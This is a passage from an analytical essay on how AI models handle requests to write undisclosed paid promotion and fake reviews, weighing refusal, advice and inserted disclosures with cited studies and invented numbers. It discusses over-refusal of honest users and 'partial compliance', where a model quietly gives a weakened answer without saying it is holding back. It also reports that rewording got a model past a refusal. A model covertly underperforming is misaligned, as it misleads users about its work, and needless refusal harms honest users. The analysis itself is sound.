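These results support partial refusals, but one part of OpenAI's method suits disguised promotion badly. The method was meant to judge the safety of the answer and rely less on guesses about the user. That works for detailed weapon instructions, which are dangerous whoever asks for them. But a caption about a serum, such as "My mornings have a new favourite step", is harmless if the writer bought the serum and misleading if the brand paid her. A grader therefore has to read the caption together with what the user said about the payment.

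Another test in OpenAI's revised policy on illicit behaviour is whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. A caption lowers it very little, since the influencer could write three sentences about a serum herself. Twenty convincing reviews in different voices lower it more, since the café owner would otherwise have to spend an evening writing them or pay a professional.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method for making refusals more helpful without changing when a model refuses. The method steers the model towards explanations and constructive alternatives. For the café owner, the model would offer the table card but would not write the reviews.

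### How users react to refusals

A user who finds a refusal insulting is less likely to accept the honest version that comes with it. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied how people react to different kinds of refusal. They recruited 480 people in the United States through Prolific, a research recruitment site. Each participant used four chatbots, covering offensive language, dangerous topics, false information and privacy, and rated two answers from each, for a total of 3,840 ratings.

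Each participant played a role. For a question about classic jokes, for example, one role was a humorist collecting material for a light-hearted book, and another was someone looking for jokes to use offensively. GPT-4o had written the chatbot's answers in advance, following one of five strategies for each.

| Strategy | What the chatbot did | Closest response to disguised promotion |
|---|---|---|
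| Direct refusal | Declined without elaboration | Flat refusal |
| Refusal with explanation | Declined and gave a reason | Refusal with reasons |
| Redirection | Declined and offered related information | Partial refusal |
| Partial compliance | Gave a vague answer without admitting that it was holding anything back | None |
| Full compliance | Answered completely | Silent compliance |

Participants liked full compliance best and direct refusals least. Explanations and redirection came in between, with explanations slightly ahead, especially on transparency. Partial compliance was the most popular kind of refusal and had less than half the negative effect of a direct refusal. Participants' reactions depended most on whether the answer matched their expectations. The intentions of the person they were playing, good or bad, made almost no difference overall.

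Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance as a design principle, but it would be a bad choice for request 2. The assistant would write a bland caption without mentioning the payment or explaining why the caption is bland. The influencer would think this was the best the assistant could do, and her followers still wouldn't learn about the payment. OpenAI also requires the assistant to be explicit about an instruction it can't follow, which rules out this approach.

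The study's redirection is closer to a partial refusal but less useful, because the chatbot suggested general resources on a safer topic, whereas a partial refusal gives the influencer a finished caption. She might therefore respond better to a partial refusal than the participants did to redirection, although the study didn't test this. The study also used single questions with no chance to reply, and the researchers couldn't check whether participants stayed in their roles.

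User satisfaction is a risky training target. People playing users with harmful aims also preferred full compliance, and nobody asked the third parties whom the answers might have hurt. An assistant trained only on influencers' ratings would probably learn to write posts that hide the payment.

### Honest users turned away

Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. It is a particular risk with promotional text because honest and deceptive requests use the same words. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 people ask for promotional text and 100 of them want to deceive readers. An assistant that refuses 80% of the deceptive requests and 10% of the honest ones turns away 80 deceivers and 90 honest users. As long as most requests are honest, even a low rate of wrongful refusal affects many people.

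Most measurements of over-refusal concern subjects more dangerous than disguised promotion. Yuan and colleagues tested models on 620 prompts about biological risks, including harmless ones that looked dangerous. The smaller model trained on safe completions was as safe as the one trained to refuse, and about half a point more helpful on the four-point scale. Zheng and colleagues gave nine models 440 questions that looked harmful but had innocent explanations. The models refused these more often than questions that looked harmless, and OLMo 2, an open model, was the most cautious. Neither study gives a refusal rate for honest marketing requests, and newer models may behave differently.

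Among honest users, researchers and moderators are the hardest to recognise, because they may need the same text as the café owner. A review site, for example, needs fake reviews to train a detector. OpenAI discusses a comparable case in which a shopkeeper asks about common shoplifting methods so that he can watch for them. The assistant should answer, even though a thief could use the same list. OpenAI regards the thief's use as misuse by the person, which it deals with through its usage policy.

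OpenAI takes a stricter line on political persuasion. When a voter asks the assistant to change his mind about a candidate, OpenAI wants it to offer general arguments that aren't tailored to him. Otherwise, anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate. The café owner could likewise claim to be training a detector. An assistant that believes him will write his reviews, but one that rejects such claims will also turn away real researchers. The assistant could reduce the problem by putting the word "sample" inside each review. A researcher can easily remove the word with software before training. The owner can remove it too, but he can no longer claim he misunderstood what the reviews were for.

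Refusing request 1 would be the clearest case of over-refusal. The influencer asked for a caption about a gift, and posting one is legal with a disclosure. She mentioned the gift without being asked, so refusing would punish her for being open.

### Rewording the request or going elsewhere

A flat refusal would also teach the user in request 2 to leave out the payment next time. She can open a new conversation and write, "Give me a short, warm caption about a vitamin C serum I love." The assistant now sees no sign of a payment, so it writes the caption and has no reason to mention disclosure. The result is the same caption that silent compliance would have produced, and the assistant has lost the chance to advise her.

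The café owner could also write twenty rough reviews himself and ask only for better grammar. OpenAI lets models edit some kinds of restricted content that users provide, since the user already has the text. But this exception doesn't override its other rules, and under the rule on illicit behaviour, models may not improve a user's own plans. If invented reviews count as illicit, the model should still refuse when he asks only for a grammar check.

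Users can sometimes get past a refusal by rewording a request without changing its substance. Yuan and colleagues give an example in which o3 received two versions of a technical question about setting off a pyrotechnic material at a distance. Both asked for exactly the same information, but o3 refused the one that began "Tell me how to" because it sounded more suspicious, and answered the more neutral one in full, with a list of components.

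An assistant might write a caption for a user who says "Keep it organic, no ad language" but refuse one who says "leave out that they paid me". If both users have mentioned a payment and both captions would hide it, refusing only the second user penalises plain speaking. The assistant would treat both alike if it checked whether each caption hid the payment. Models can also answer identical requests differently. In the *DeflectBench* test, GPT-5.5 received each request for a fallacious argument five times, and in about 7.5% of cases it refused some but not all of the five. A user who was refused in one of those cases could have succeeded by asking again.

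Users can also switch to another assistant, and how many do so probably depends on what they want. An influencer who already knows what she wants to say can write one caption herself in two minutes, so a refusal hardly delays her. Writing twenty distinct reviews takes longer, and an owner who was only considering it may give up. The marketing firm has the most to gain from switching, because it can replace the model once and avoid refusals for every later post.

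### One hundred requests

An invented example helps compare refusal with the other responses. Of 100 people who ask for a caption about a product they were paid to promote or received free, 40 would disclose the payment or gift anyway, 40 don't know they should, and 20 mean to hide it. Ten of those 20 tell the assistant this, as the user in request 2 does.

Suppose that, of the people who don't know the rule, half disclose if the assistant advises it and three quarters keep a disclosure line if the assistant inserts one. The 20 who mean to hide the connection ignore the advice and delete the line. If the assistant refuses, 80% of the people who wouldn't have disclosed write the caption some other way and publish it without a disclosure.

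| Response | How the undisclosed posts arise | Undisclosed posts |
|---|---|---|
| Silence for everyone | 40 unaware + 20 hiding | 60 |
| Advice for everyone | 20 unaware + 20 hiding | 40 |
| Inserted line for everyone | 10 unaware + 20 hiding | 30 |
| Flat refusal for everyone | 80% of 60 | 48 |
| Refusal for the 10 who state concealment, advice for the rest | 8 refused + 10 hiding quietly + 20 unaware | 38 |

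Refusing everyone denies help to the 40 people who would have disclosed and to the 40 who don't know the rule, half of whom would have followed advice to disclose. If a share *p* of people publish anyway after a refusal, refusing everyone leaves 60 × *p* undisclosed posts, while advising everyone leaves 40. Refusal therefore leaves fewer undisclosed posts than advice only if *p* is below two thirds, and fewer than inserting a disclosure line only if *p* is below one half.

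A refusal with reasons could do better than a flat one because it can teach people the rule. If half of the unaware users learned it and disclosed when they wrote their own captions, 40 potential non-disclosers would remain. If 80% of them published anyway, there would be 32 undisclosed posts, eight fewer than with advice. But to achieve this, the assistant would have refused 100 people, 80 of whom did not want to deceive anyone.

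Refusing only the ten who state their intention avoids most of that drawback, but it prevents only two more undisclosed posts than advising everyone. If five of the ten accept an honest version and four of the other five publish anyway, the total falls from 38 to 34. Inserting a disclosure line for the remaining 90, instead of advising them, would prevent ten more undisclosed posts.

### What the numbers leave out

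The example counts every undisclosed post equally, whether or not the praise is true. A caption seen by 300 followers adds as much to the total as one seen by 300,000, and praise for a decent serum adds as much as praise for a useless supplement. The café owner's reviews don't belong in the count, because a disclosure wouldn't make them honest.

The percentages might also change once users know how the assistant behaves. If the ten people who state their intention learn that stating it leads to a refusal, they will stop doing so, and the refusal will no longer prevent any posts. If most assistants refused, fewer people would find another way to get the caption and the 80% would fall, but a developer deciding on its own can't assume that other developers will make the same choice.

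Most importantly, the count leaves out the assistant's own part in the deception. Of the ten people who say they want to conceal the promotion, eight publish a misleading caption even after a refusal, but the assistant wrote none of those captions. If it had complied, it would have written ten captions that it knew were meant to mislead. If knowingly helping with a wrong is objectionable even when the wrong would happen anyway, as when someone drives burglars to a house they could have walked to, the assistant has a reason to refuse however few posts its refusal prevents.

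A critic could answer that refusing for this reason does more to keep the assistant's record clean than to serve anyone's interests. It isn't obvious that an AI model is entitled to a clear conscience, and refusing doesn't help the influencer's followers if a competing model writes the misleading caption instead. The developer's responsibility is harder to dismiss, because the developer chose how the model would respond to a stated plan to deceive. The developer can meet that responsibility and still help the user by having the model offer her the honest caption.
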